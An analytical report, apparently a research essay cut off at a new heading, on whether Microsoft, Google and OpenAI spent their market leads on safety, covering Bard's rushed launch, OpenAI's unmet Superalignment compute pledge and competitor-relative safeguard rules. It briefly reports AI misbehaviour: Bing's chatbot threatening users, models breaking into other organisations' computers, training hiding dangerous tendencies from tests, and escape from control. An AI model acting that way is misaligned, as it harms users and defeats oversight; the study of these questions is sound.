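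The evidence from 2025 is mixed. In July hackers, some of them linked to China, broke into more than 400 organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after the company's first patch failed to fix the flaw. The same month, journalists revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems, supervised by Americans who often knew less than they did. Microsoft ended the practice within days. In September Senator Ron Wyden asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company for negligence.

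Also in July, the researcher Dirk-jan Mollema told Microsoft about a flaw that could have let an attacker take control of almost any organisation's cloud accounts. Like the 2023 flaw, it was a failure to check where a digital pass had come from. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days and found no sign that anyone had used it. Microsoft responded far better than it had to Harris, but the initiative's most important system still contained a potentially disastrous flaw 20 months after the work began.

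### Spending that follows a shock

Microsoft's defence is that well-resourced state attackers can breach careful firms too. Smith told the committee that the company tracks more than 300 state-backed groups, and that Russian hackers who once would have left a computer when discovered had begun to stay and fight for control of it. This is a good reason not to judge a firm by its number of breaches, because a dominant supplier will attract the best attackers and so may suffer more breaches than a smaller rival that takes less care.

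This defence is weaker for the 2023 intrusion. Google and Amazon face the same hostile governments, and the Board compared the companies' precautions, not their number of breaches. Smith accepted that stronger steps would have prevented the attacks. A key from 2016 also still worked in 2023, which the Chinese hackers' skill doesn't explain.

Microsoft's dominance gave it the money to make security repairs on a scale that few other companies could manage. But in every case, it spent the money after a public failure, and after customers or the government had demanded a response. In Duo's *CSRB*, Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security employee, compares the company to self-healing Roman cement, which recovers from repeated hits. Her comparison is kind to Microsoft, since other people suffered much of the damage.

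For a shock to change Microsoft's course, the failure also had to be clearly its own, and an official body had to say so in public. SolarWinds was a larger attack than Storm-0558, but Microsoft could blame its customers' defences, and the neglect continued. Research on software patches similarly found that companies moved faster once a flaw was public. A firm with a lead seems able to afford larger repairs, but when it starts them seems to depend on whether its failures are exposed.

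Microsoft had time and money to spare in both 2000 and 2014, yet it neglected security. This counts against the simplest version of the reinvestment claim, in which a firm with those resources looks for dangers before anyone is hurt. However, Microsoft's history can't show how often secure leaders behave this way, and the company was never equally secure in all its markets.

### What a frontier lab could not copy

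Microsoft could learn from security disasters because it survived them, as did nearly everyone else. A company can patch software after an attack, and the patch protects every computer that installs it. But the Slammer worm of 2003 spread through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier, because many owners hadn't installed the patch. A frontier lab that runs its model on its own computers is better placed in this respect, since it can change or withdraw the model for everyone in a day.

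That advantage disappears if somebody steals the model. When Microsoft discovered that hackers had its signing key, it cancelled the key within days, and the login tokens they had forged with it stopped working. A lab cannot cancel a stolen copy of a model, which the thief can run anywhere.

Repairing an AI model is also less certain than repairing a program. A programmer who finds a flaw in Windows can usually change the faulty lines and test that the attack no longer works. A dangerous tendency in a model isn't located in particular lines, and more training may remove it or may only stop it from appearing in the tests.

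Microsoft neglected security for years, stopped work for ten weeks in 2002 to repair it, and took five years to release the next Windows, but it still kept its lead and nearly all its customers. A lab that leads by a few weeks probably could not manage a repair on that scale unless its rivals stopped work too.

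## Google's restraint with chatbots before ChatGPT

Microsoft spent heavily on security only after attackers had exposed its failures. Google is a better test of whether a leader will hold back before anyone gets hurt. It had a capable chatbot nearly three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but did not release it to the public.

### A leader in research and in search

Google had good reasons to feel secure. It had owned the AI lab DeepMind since 2014, and in 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Its search business took in $149 billion in 2021. The Justice Department, which was suing Google over its search monopoly, said Google collected 16 times as much search data as its closest competitor (Alba and Nylen, 2023, *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*).

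Google was also ahead in chatbots. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) presented Meena, which Google's researchers had trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Human judges rated whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% across the two questions and people averaged 86%, while no other chatbot in the test scored above 56%. Google then built a successor, LaMDA, with up to 137 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

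Google acted as if it had plenty of time, but its lead over OpenAI was probably small by then, if it existed at all. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, to selected users in 2020. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told the *Washington Post* in January 2023 only that ChatGPT's technology wasn't necessarily better than Google's.

### Principles, reviews and a chatbot kept indoors

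In June 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published seven AI Principles, including commitments to build and test AI for safety and to avoid unfair bias. He was responding to employee protests against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and to public dislike of a demonstration of Duplex, an AI system that phoned restaurants without saying it was a machine.

Google set up reviews to apply the principles. Google's *Responsible AI* describes risk assessments, ethics reviews and executives accountable for the results. The company scored products on matters such as child safety and fairness before release. But Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg article based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers, cites two employees who said that ethics reviews of products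 were almost entirely voluntary, except in Google's cloud business and in sensitive areas such as biometrics and children.

Google's leaders nevertheless refused to release Meena, even in a limited form. Gaurav Nemade, the chatbot's product manager until 2020, said they thought it fell short of the AI Principles on safety and fairness. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, reprinted from the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the chatbot's developers then tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. Google ran experiments but never offered the public a demo. In May 2021, Pichai showed an audience two recorded conversations in which LaMDA played Pluto and a paper airplane. Some consumers got a restricted version in August 2022 through an app for testing prototypes.

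Google used some of this time to make the chatbot safer. *LaMDA* (2022) reports that making the model larger improved the quality of its replies more than their safety or accuracy. The researchers paid people to label harmful replies, trained a classifier on the labels, and used it to filter LaMDA's candidate replies. They also gave LaMDA access to a search system, a calculator and a translator so it could check facts instead of inventing them. This work and the accompanying delay count as safety reinvestment if the aim was to prevent harm.

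While Google held back its chatbots, it kept training larger models and publishing much of what it learned. OpenAI built ChatGPT partly on that research. Google's restraint delayed its own product but did little to slow the field.

### Reasons for waiting

Before ChatGPT's release, when Google had no need to excuse being late, its executives were already citing safety as a reason to hold back chatbots. Four weeks before the release, Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google research leader, told the Associated Press in an interview carried by Fortune (2023) that it would not be responsible to let people "produce stuff en masse without any controls." Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran search, testified a year later that Google had worried about false and toxic answers. Pichai recalls in The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai says Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch* that the internal chatbot was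 "a lot more toxic" and that running a search engine had given Google a higher bar for quality.

They were also worried about embarrassment. At a staff meeting in December 2022, Jeff Dean, the head of AI, said that the "reputational risk" obliged Google to act more conservatively than a small startup, according to Entrepreneur. Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* reports that Nemade considered the main obstacle to be public relations, along with the memory of Tay. Microsoft had withdrawn that chatbot within a day in 2016 after users got it to praise Hitler. Fear of a scandal can make a company safer, but only against harms that people would notice and blame on the company.

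Other people thought Google was protecting its revenue. A chatbot that gives one good answer leaves little reason to click on an advertisement, and advertising brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue, as Grant and Metz pointed out in the *New York Times*. In the May 2023 *Washington Post* article *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman said that Google had not been cautious at all and that they simply "weren't willing to undermine their existing revenue streams." The Justice Department argued much the same at the antitrust trial.

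All of these sources had something to gain from their accounts. Suleyman was running a rival chatbot company, the Justice Department needed to show that Google's monopoly had harmed consumers, and Google needed to show that it hadn't. Ghahramani's remark is slightly stronger evidence than the later explanations because he made it before the trial and before ChatGPT.

### Slowness and the treatment of critics

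Some of the delay looks like ordinary bureaucracy. A former employee told Bloomberg that access to Google's best models was so hard to get that its engineers often tried out ideas on other companies' models first. Employees had also sent memos for years proposing a chat feature for search, according to *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a *Washington Post* article reprinted in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*. Daniel De Freitas, who started Meena, and Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left in late 2021 to found their own chatbot company. Pichai had asked them to stay but would not promise to release LaMDA.

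Google tolerated delays to its products more readily than criticism of its research. In December 2020 it parted with Timnit Gebru, who led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru had co-written a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use, the biases they absorb from the web, and how easily fluent text misleads people. Gebru says Google fired her because she refused to retract the paper and complained about this in an email to colleagues. Google says the paper ignored relevant research. It also says it didn't fire Gebru but accepted her resignation, since she had said she would leave unless the company met certain conditions. Gebru replied that she had only asked to discuss the conditions and had not resigned.

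Google dismissed Mitchell two months later, saying she had broken its rules on confidential files. In May 2021 it promised to double its AI ethics team. But one former employee told Bloomberg that managers discouraged work on fairness because it got in the way of "real work", and that this affected the employee's performance review. Gebru said her team had never had much power, and that "if we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting."

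Google withheld a language model because of its dangers and, in the same year, fell out with a researcher who wrote about them. Both make sense if executives mainly feared bad publicity, since a critical paper could embarrass the company as much as a toxic chatbot. The dispute also suggests that the restraint depended on the executives' own worries, because the specialists in these dangers could not enforce it.

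### Code red and the launch of Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google changed course within weeks:

- In December, management declared a "code red" and reassigned staff to build AI products, including teams from Trust and Safety. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her reviewers that products must still score 100% on child safety, but that 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness.
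- In January 2023, Khaleej Times carried a *New York Times* report on internal slides. They described a "Green Lane" for faster reviews, a plan to let product teams do some reviews themselves, and an intention to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept. For some products, Google would try to curb toxic and false output rather than prevent it. The same month, Google and its parent company cut 12,000 jobs, at least three of them in the responsible AI team.
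- On 6 February, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA.
- In March, Gennai overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team had said that Bard was not ready and could cause harm. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March and called it an experiment.

Gennai says the decision was not hers alone. She added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Some employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots, but others had found it alarming in tests. One said its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal request that Google not launch it.

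Most of these details come from leaks and unnamed employees, and unhappy employees are more likely to talk to reporters. But Gennai confirmed in a statement that her team had objected and that senior leaders went ahead.

### Safety, search revenue or inertia

Google launched Bard before it had fixed the chatbot's answers, which suggests that it hadn't been waiting only to make them safer. In April 2023, Pichai admitted on television that nobody had solved the problem of models inventing facts (Fortune, 2023). But millions of people were already using ChatGPT, so holding Bard back would protect the public less than before, and even a sincerely cautious company might have launched it. This argument applies less well to the lower fairness score, because biased answers from Bard would harm its users just as much whether or not ChatGPT existed.

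Google's interest in protecting search explains the timing better. A firm gains little by launching something that replaces its own profitable product (economists call this the replacement effect), until a rival threatens to replace it anyway. Google also kept Bard separate from search. In *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023), the executive in charge of Bard calls it "not search". As late as October 2023, people could get AI-written answers in Google's search engine only by signing up for a trial, which was available in three countries.

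But Google was also cautious with a product that posed no obvious threat to search advertising. In May 2022 it presented Imagen, which generates images from text, but withheld it because of possible misuse and bias. Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google fired after he claimed LaMDA was sentient, said that Google had planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of 2022. If he is right, Google was preparing to risk some of its search revenue before ChatGPT forced it to.

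If inertia had been the main obstacle, Google could have sped up its reviews without lowering its standards. The Green Lane may be such a change, but the lower fairness score and the overruled evaluation are not. The Justice Department argued that Google must have been holding back on purpose because it launched Bard so quickly once it had to. The quick launch doesn't prove this, because an emergency can also make a slow company act quickly, as Cyert and March would expect.

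Fear of bad publicity probably explains more than any of these alone. Before ChatGPT, releasing a chatbot could cause Google a scandal and would earn it little, but afterwards having no chatbot looked like the bigger risk. Gebru interpreted the reversal roughly this way. The same fear would also explain how Google handled Imagen and treated its critics. But the company's safety standards were more than a pretext, since it had to lower some of them and overrule its own reviewers to move faster.

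### Restraint that depended on feeling ahead

The reversal is consistent with the reinvestment claim. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, and Google did the same. Google was as rich in March 2023 as it had been a year earlier, and it still dominated search. More than two years later, the judge in the antitrust case found that no rival had taken market share from it, according to MLex. When Google relaxed its standards, it still had its money and its main market, but it was no longer confident that it could safely wait. This is some of the best evidence that a lead can produce restraint that money alone does not.

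Google's case is also evidence of how easily such restraint ends. Google had principles, scores and reviewers, but the executives who wanted to launch could change the passing score and overrule the reviewers. NASA had the same weakness when its managers waived their own launch restriction before each flight. A rule that senior managers could not waive might have stayed in force after Google lost its lead.

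The years of waiting had not put Google clearly ahead on safety either. In Google's own comparison, its tools were worse than OpenAI's at identifying hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content, although OpenAI had reported its own figures. Riedl thought OpenAI had gained a real advantage from two years of public feedback on its models. Google spared the public some harm by withholding LaMDA, but it gave up a way to find the model's faults. A small group of outside testers might have found many of them with much less risk than a public release, and LaMDA's developers had asked Google to give outside researchers access.

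Google also misjudged its lead. It waited until a rival publicly overtook it, then had four months to do work it could have spread over two years. The effects continued while it was behind. Two years into the effort to catch up, Sergey Brin told staff to stop "building nanny products" and complained of too many filters, according to PYMNTS's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks*. Some of those filters may have blocked harmless requests, so removing them would not necessarily make the products more dangerous. But a lab that plans to use its lead to be cautious also needs to decide, while it is still ahead, which precautions it will keep if it falls behind.

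## OpenAI's safety resourcing while it led the market

After hurrying Google into launching Bard, OpenAI spent about a year at the top of Epoch's index with GPT-4, starting in March 2023. If a lead funds safety, the evidence should be easiest to find at OpenAI in that year. In July 2023 the company also promised a fifth of its computing power to a single safety problem, so outsiders can compare its actions with that promise.

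### A long lead and too few chips

ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023, according to UBS analysts, and OpenAI reported 300 million weekly users by December 2024. Google announced its first serious competitor to GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, in December 2023 and released it two months later. Until then, OpenAI had both the most popular chatbot and the most capable model on the market.

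Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sometimes talked as if the company's lead were safe. In April 2023 he said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. Two months later, someone at an event in India asked him whether a local team with $10 million could build a competing model, and he called the idea "totally hopeless".

The threat to OpenAI's lead was Google, not a team with $10 million. Google had far more money than OpenAI, designed its own AI chips and had declared an emergency, and OpenAI could not tell how good Google's unreleased models were. Nobody in 2023 knew that GPT-4 would stay ahead for a year, so the lead may have felt much less secure at the time than it looks in hindsight.

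OpenAI was also short of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that he would be glad if people used ChatGPT less, because the company didn't have enough GPUs. In November it stopped selling new ChatGPT subscriptions for about four weeks because it couldn't serve any more customers. In 2024 it expected to lose about $5 billion.

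OpenAI had a capability lead but little slack, nearly the reverse of Google's position in 2026. It turned out to have plenty of time before rivals caught up, but customers or other researchers were waiting for every chip it gave to safety research. We might therefore expect such a leader to give safety work time more readily than computing power, which is roughly what OpenAI did.

### Six months with GPT-4

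OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It says it spent more than six months of that time making the model safer. More than 50 outside specialists, in fields such as chemistry and cybersecurity, looked for ways to misuse the model. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire money and computing power without help. By OpenAI's measurements, the finished model was 82% less likely than its predecessor to comply with a request it should refuse.

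This counts as safety reinvestment, and it is probably the best evidence in OpenAI's favour. A company that expected a rival to release an equally good model within weeks would have found it much harder to wait. OpenAI was also using the time to turn the model into a product, and the delay began before ChatGPT made it the market leader. But its staff already knew that their model was well beyond anything available to the public.

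Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, was less patient and tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before the companies' joint safety board had reviewed the test. A former OpenAI researcher made this public in June 2024. Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed it. In February 2023, five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft began opening a Bing chatbot built on the model to the public, and users soon got it to threaten them. A partner with the same model can therefore undermine a lab's restraint if the partner is trying to catch up in its own market, as Microsoft was in search.

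### The 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team to work on controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike, who already ran OpenAI's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). They gave themselves four years to solve the problem. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

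OpenAI's promise of 20% covered only the computing power it had "secured to date" in July 2023, and its computing power was about to grow very fast. Many people took the promise to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI had, and the South China Morning Post reported it that way. Leike wrote that 20% was not a small amount, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

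The team did not know exactly what the promise meant either. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said OpenAI never told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the total in the fourth.

The choice makes an enormous difference. OpenAI's finance chief later put its computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. If we treat the 2023 figure as the amount secured by July of that year, we can work out what share of OpenAI's total each version of the promise would have given to superalignment:

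| What OpenAI might have meant | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all its computing power, as it grows | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 amount, every year | 20% | 7% | 2% |
| A twentieth of the 2023 amount, every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.5% |

The lower two rows would be higher if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Even so, because OpenAI's computing power triples every year, the company could have fully kept its promise of a fixed amount and still let the safety share fall to a few percent within two years. The promise is therefore weak evidence of the company's priorities.

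### How OpenAI handled the requests

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%, however that figure was interpreted. OpenAI allocated computing power every quarter, and Superalignment's regular share was far below that. Researchers could request extra "flex" computing power between allocations, but the company's leaders routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

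The team still did some research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weak model supervised the training of a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people trying to supervise something smarter than themselves. According to one of Kahn's sources, the team couldn't pursue its more ambitious ideas because it lacked chips.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team of about 25 people. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

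OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but it could have made a partial defence. It had pledged the computing power to the problem, not to one team, and had written that it expected many teams to contribute, though no published figures show that other teams made up the difference. Less than one of the four years had passed, but a company that planned to use most of the computing power in the fourth year would be unlikely to have closed the main team in the first. A team of 25 might also have struggled to use a fifth of the company's chips well, but that would better explain a small allocation than the refusals, because the team had plans for the chips it requested.

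Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then rehired him within days. Sutskever had voted to fire him and never came back to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. A sixth source said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning, which would mean OpenAI was already neglecting its promise while GPT-4 was unmatched. If the other five are right, office politics may explain much of the decline, although Google was also catching up in the same months.

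When nobody can measure a pledge, people have to rely on the word of the person who made it, and several of Altman's colleagues doubted his. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarises an article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who drew on memos about Altman compiled by staff including Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Farrow and Marantz described the memos as a record of alleged deceptions, and some board members thought they proved that nobody should trust Altman with the technology. Sutskever and Amodei both went on to found competing companies, in Amodei's case as a co-founder of Anthropic, though Sutskever had worked beside Altman for years.

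### The people who left

Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers who had left in the months before Leike and Sutskever. By August, nearly half of the staff who worked on the long-term risks of AGI had left, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024).

In October, Miles Brundage resigned and OpenAI dissolved the AGI Readiness team he led, which had studied whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. Rosie Campbell, who worked with him, left soon after. In a message to colleagues that Futurism published, she said some of the changes over the past year had unsettled her.

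The safety researcher Steven Adler left in November. He explained his decision two months later in posts covered by Nolan (2025), calling the race to AGI a very risky gamble. He blamed the industry as a whole more than OpenAI, arguing that even a lab that wants to be responsible has to hurry if others cut corners to catch up.

Departures are an imperfect measure of what a company spends on safety. The company can hire replacements, and some of the people who left OpenAI continued the same work elsewhere, as Leike did at Anthropic. Dissolving a team can also be a genuine reorganisation rather than a cut. Microsoft made that argument when it broke up its Trustworthy Computing group in 2014, and OpenAI likewise moved members of both teams into other parts of the company.

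People who leave in anger are also more likely to talk, but until May 2024, OpenAI employees who left without signing an agreement never to criticise the company risked losing shares that could be worth more than all their other savings. Altman said he hadn't known about the threat, that OpenAI had never carried it out, and that he was embarrassed by it. While it lasted, outsiders probably heard less criticism than former employees had.

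When these people left, OpenAI lost their knowledge of the dangers and their willingness to object. They would have been the most likely to notice when a budget or a test fell short.

### Nine days to test GPT-4o

In December 2023, while it still led the market, OpenAI made a real addition to its safety checks, the Preparedness Framework. The framework required staff to rate each new model from low to critical on four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act on its own. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below on all four once safeguards were in place.

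GPT-4o was the first major test of the framework, and staff had only nine days for safety testing before the launch, according to people who spoke to Fortune (2024). OpenAI launched the model on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that executives had wanted to pre-empt Google. One employee told the *Washington Post* that the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe.

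GPT-4o had much less safety testing than GPT-4, but comparing its nine days with GPT-4's six months exaggerates the difference. GPT-4o was faster and handled speech and images more naturally, but it was not much more capable than models already on sale, so it needed less testing for new dangers. More than 100 outside testers had been trying early versions since March, and the nine days seem to refer to OpenAI's own evaluations near the end of testing. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful but said it had not cut corners.

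After releasing the rest of GPT-4o, OpenAI also delayed the riskiest part, the new voice feature, by about a month, partly to get better at detecting and refusing some kinds of content. That same spring, it decided against a general release of Voice Engine, a model that can copy a person's voice from 15 seconds of speech.

In the full safety assessment that OpenAI published in August, GPT-4o scored medium risk for persuasion and low for everything else, levels at which the framework allowed release. The result suggests that the hurry did no great harm, but OpenAI had not published it when it released the model. If the staff had found a serious problem on the ninth day, they would have had to ask executives to cancel an event timed to upstage Google.

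### Evidence given under oath

Most of this evidence comes from leaks and unnamed sources, but some of the people involved have since testified under oath. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued the company in 2024 for abandoning its charitable mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026.

Murati's testimony was the most damaging on safety. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no." Murati was hardly opposed to the company's commercial side, since Kahn's sources had named her among those who denied chips to the Superalignment team. She had also wanted Altman to stay as chief executive because she feared that OpenAI would fall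 apart without him, according to *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

Musk's lawyers said that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had told others it didn't need one, which seems to be the same episode. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom they had hired, said no board should tolerate such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. The lawyers had asked him to assume these facts, so his testimony doesn't help to establish them. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, when no rival had yet released anything better than GPT-4, so if OpenAI skipped the review, it did so while it led the market.

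Campbell told the jury that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research toward products during her years there. She also worried that the board members who joined after Altman's return had less safety experience than those they replaced. She said OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without the kind of work the two closed teams did. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether developing AI took huge amounts of computing power, of the kind Microsoft supplied. Campbell agreed that commercial products needed it but said the mission did not necessarily need it.

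Shivon Zilis, a former board member, testified that the board was extremely concerned that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without communicating with it. She works for one of Elon Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness. But if her account is accurate, it weakens the case for relying on a board to keep a leading lab careful, because a board can't weigh the risks of a product it doesn't know about.

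Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who heads the safety committee of OpenAI's board, gave a more favourable picture. He said about 200 people at the company worked on safety, with separate teams for safeguards, dangerous capabilities, alignment and rules for how models should behave. The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) adds that, by his account, other teams had taken over some of the research from the two teams OpenAI closed. This is good evidence that the company did not give up on safety, but it describes OpenAI in 2026, when it employed thousands of people, and doesn't show what share of the company's chips those 200 could use.

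Kolter's committee also dates from 2024. That September, OpenAI made it independent of management and gave it the power to delay a release, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. Altman gave up his seat on it. In The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release or demanded changes to one. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra when the model fell short of its safety standard, according to Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a report that OpenAI disbanded the team behind the Preparedness Framework in July 2026, which the company denies.

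In his defence, Altman testified that only a for-profit company could raise enough money to develop AI that was both powerful and safe, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. This is the usual argument for growing first and paying for safety out of the proceeds. The 20% pledge is a fair test of that argument, since OpenAI had raised billions from Microsoft only months before making it, and the team still did not get the chips it was promised.

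On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find for OpenAI. Its role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, as DW reported. Fortune (2026) reports that the jury decided only that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Jurors therefore never had to decide whether they believed Murati, Campbell or Altman. They would not have been judging OpenAI's safety record in any case, since the judge had told the lawyers early in the trial that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC News.

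### Complacency, expansion or fear of rivals

Complacency explains the refused requests only if OpenAI's success made failure seem unlikely to the people who refused them. There is little evidence that it did. Altman signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Brundage thought that the leaders knew they were unprepared. They were also moving fast, since GPT-4o's testers had to rush to keep up. The best evidence for complacency is the review that Altman allegedly skipped for GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of a model that had been on sale for eight months without a disaster. NASA's managers reasoned in a similar way about the shuttle. The explanation would be much stronger if minutes showed executives saying that alignment research could wait because nothing had gone wrong so far. It would fail if the minutes showed that they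 accepted the danger was serious and gave the chips to something else anyway.

Under the expansion explanation, OpenAI could have understood the danger and still denied safety research chips quarter after quarter, because each chip had a more profitable use. Leike and Campbell both described the company in these terms, and it would explain why the team could be short of chips even while GPT-4 was far ahead. But Leike's "shiny products" may have been only part of the competition for chips. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, with only about $2 billion of that going to running models for users. Most of the rest paid for research and experiments, so the Superalignment team was probably losing chips to colleagues building the next model as well as to ChatGPT's customers. Expansion would be the wrong explanation if OpenAI had refused those colleagues'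 requests just as often, or if safety research's share of chips had risen as new ones arrived.

If fear of rivals made OpenAI less careful, its care should have declined as they caught up. It spent more than six months on GPT-4 when nobody was close, but rushed the tests of GPT-4o when Google and Anthropic had drawn level. It also launched GPT-4o the day before Google's conference, which is hard to explain unless it had a rival in mind. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts this pattern, and Google's behaviour after ChatGPT's release fits it too. Fear is a weaker explanation for the team's chip shortage, which may have begun when OpenAI's lead was widest, and for the skipped review. We could rule out fear as the cause of the shortage if we found records of OpenAI turning down the team's requests for chips as often in August 2023 as in the following spring. To rule it out for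 GPT-4o, we would need to learn that OpenAI chose the launch date for an unrelated reason.

OpenAI's reply to Leike suggests a more flattering explanation. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that it should learn about safety mainly by testing the models it was building, with less emphasis on theories about future ones. Many researchers would agree, and if OpenAI had only moved chips from one kind of safety work to the other, the share it spent on safety wouldn't have fallen. But spending on tests should then have grown as Superalignment shrank, and the nine days for GPT-4o, in the same month that OpenAI closed the team, suggest that it didn't.

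Expansion therefore looks like the best explanation for the missing chips, and fear of Google for the hurried launch. Complacency has the least support, though it might explain the skipped review. This evidence only partly supports the reinvestment claim. While it was furthest ahead, OpenAI delayed GPT-4 and promised an unusual amount of computing power to safety. It turned out to have time for the delay, but keeping the promise would have required scarce chips, and after Sutskever left, nobody on the team had enough influence to get them.

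## What leading labs have promised and done with their margin

OpenAI was able to fall short of its 20% pledge partly because it had never explained what the pledge meant. Frontier labs have also published longer rules about when they will hold a model back, and several allow themselves to relax their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. Anthropic has also promised to use a large enough lead for safety, making the reinvestment claim company policy. In the summer of 2026, several labs admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, and they had to decide what to stop.

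### Permission to loosen safeguards

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published frameworks for handling severe risks from their models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took some account of competitors' models. The brief, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, is about marginal risk, which here means the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

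The clearest example is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025. If another lab develops or releases a model with a dangerous capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards on four conditions:

- It can rigorously confirm what the other lab has done.
- The change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
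- Its safeguards remain stricter than the other lab's, and it shares information to prove this.

The reasoning is that if a terrorist can already get help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model may protect nobody. But the terrorist may not know about the rival's model, or may do more harm by using both. Other dangers add up across models. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second like it could double the risk. They also find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

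OpenAI's last condition would prevent a downward spiral if labs could see each other's safeguards clearly. But suppose two labs start with equally strong safeguards, and each underestimates the other's by 10% because some are hidden. The first lab cuts its safeguards to just above 90% of their original strength, where it thinks its rival's are. The rival sees this as 81% and cuts its own to just above that. After six such cuts, the laxer lab is at about 53%, and each lab still believes it is the more careful one. Rigorous confirmation should stop this, but Williams and colleagues doubt that labs have the information for it, because labs struggle to measure even their own models and safeguards.

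### A duty to use a lead

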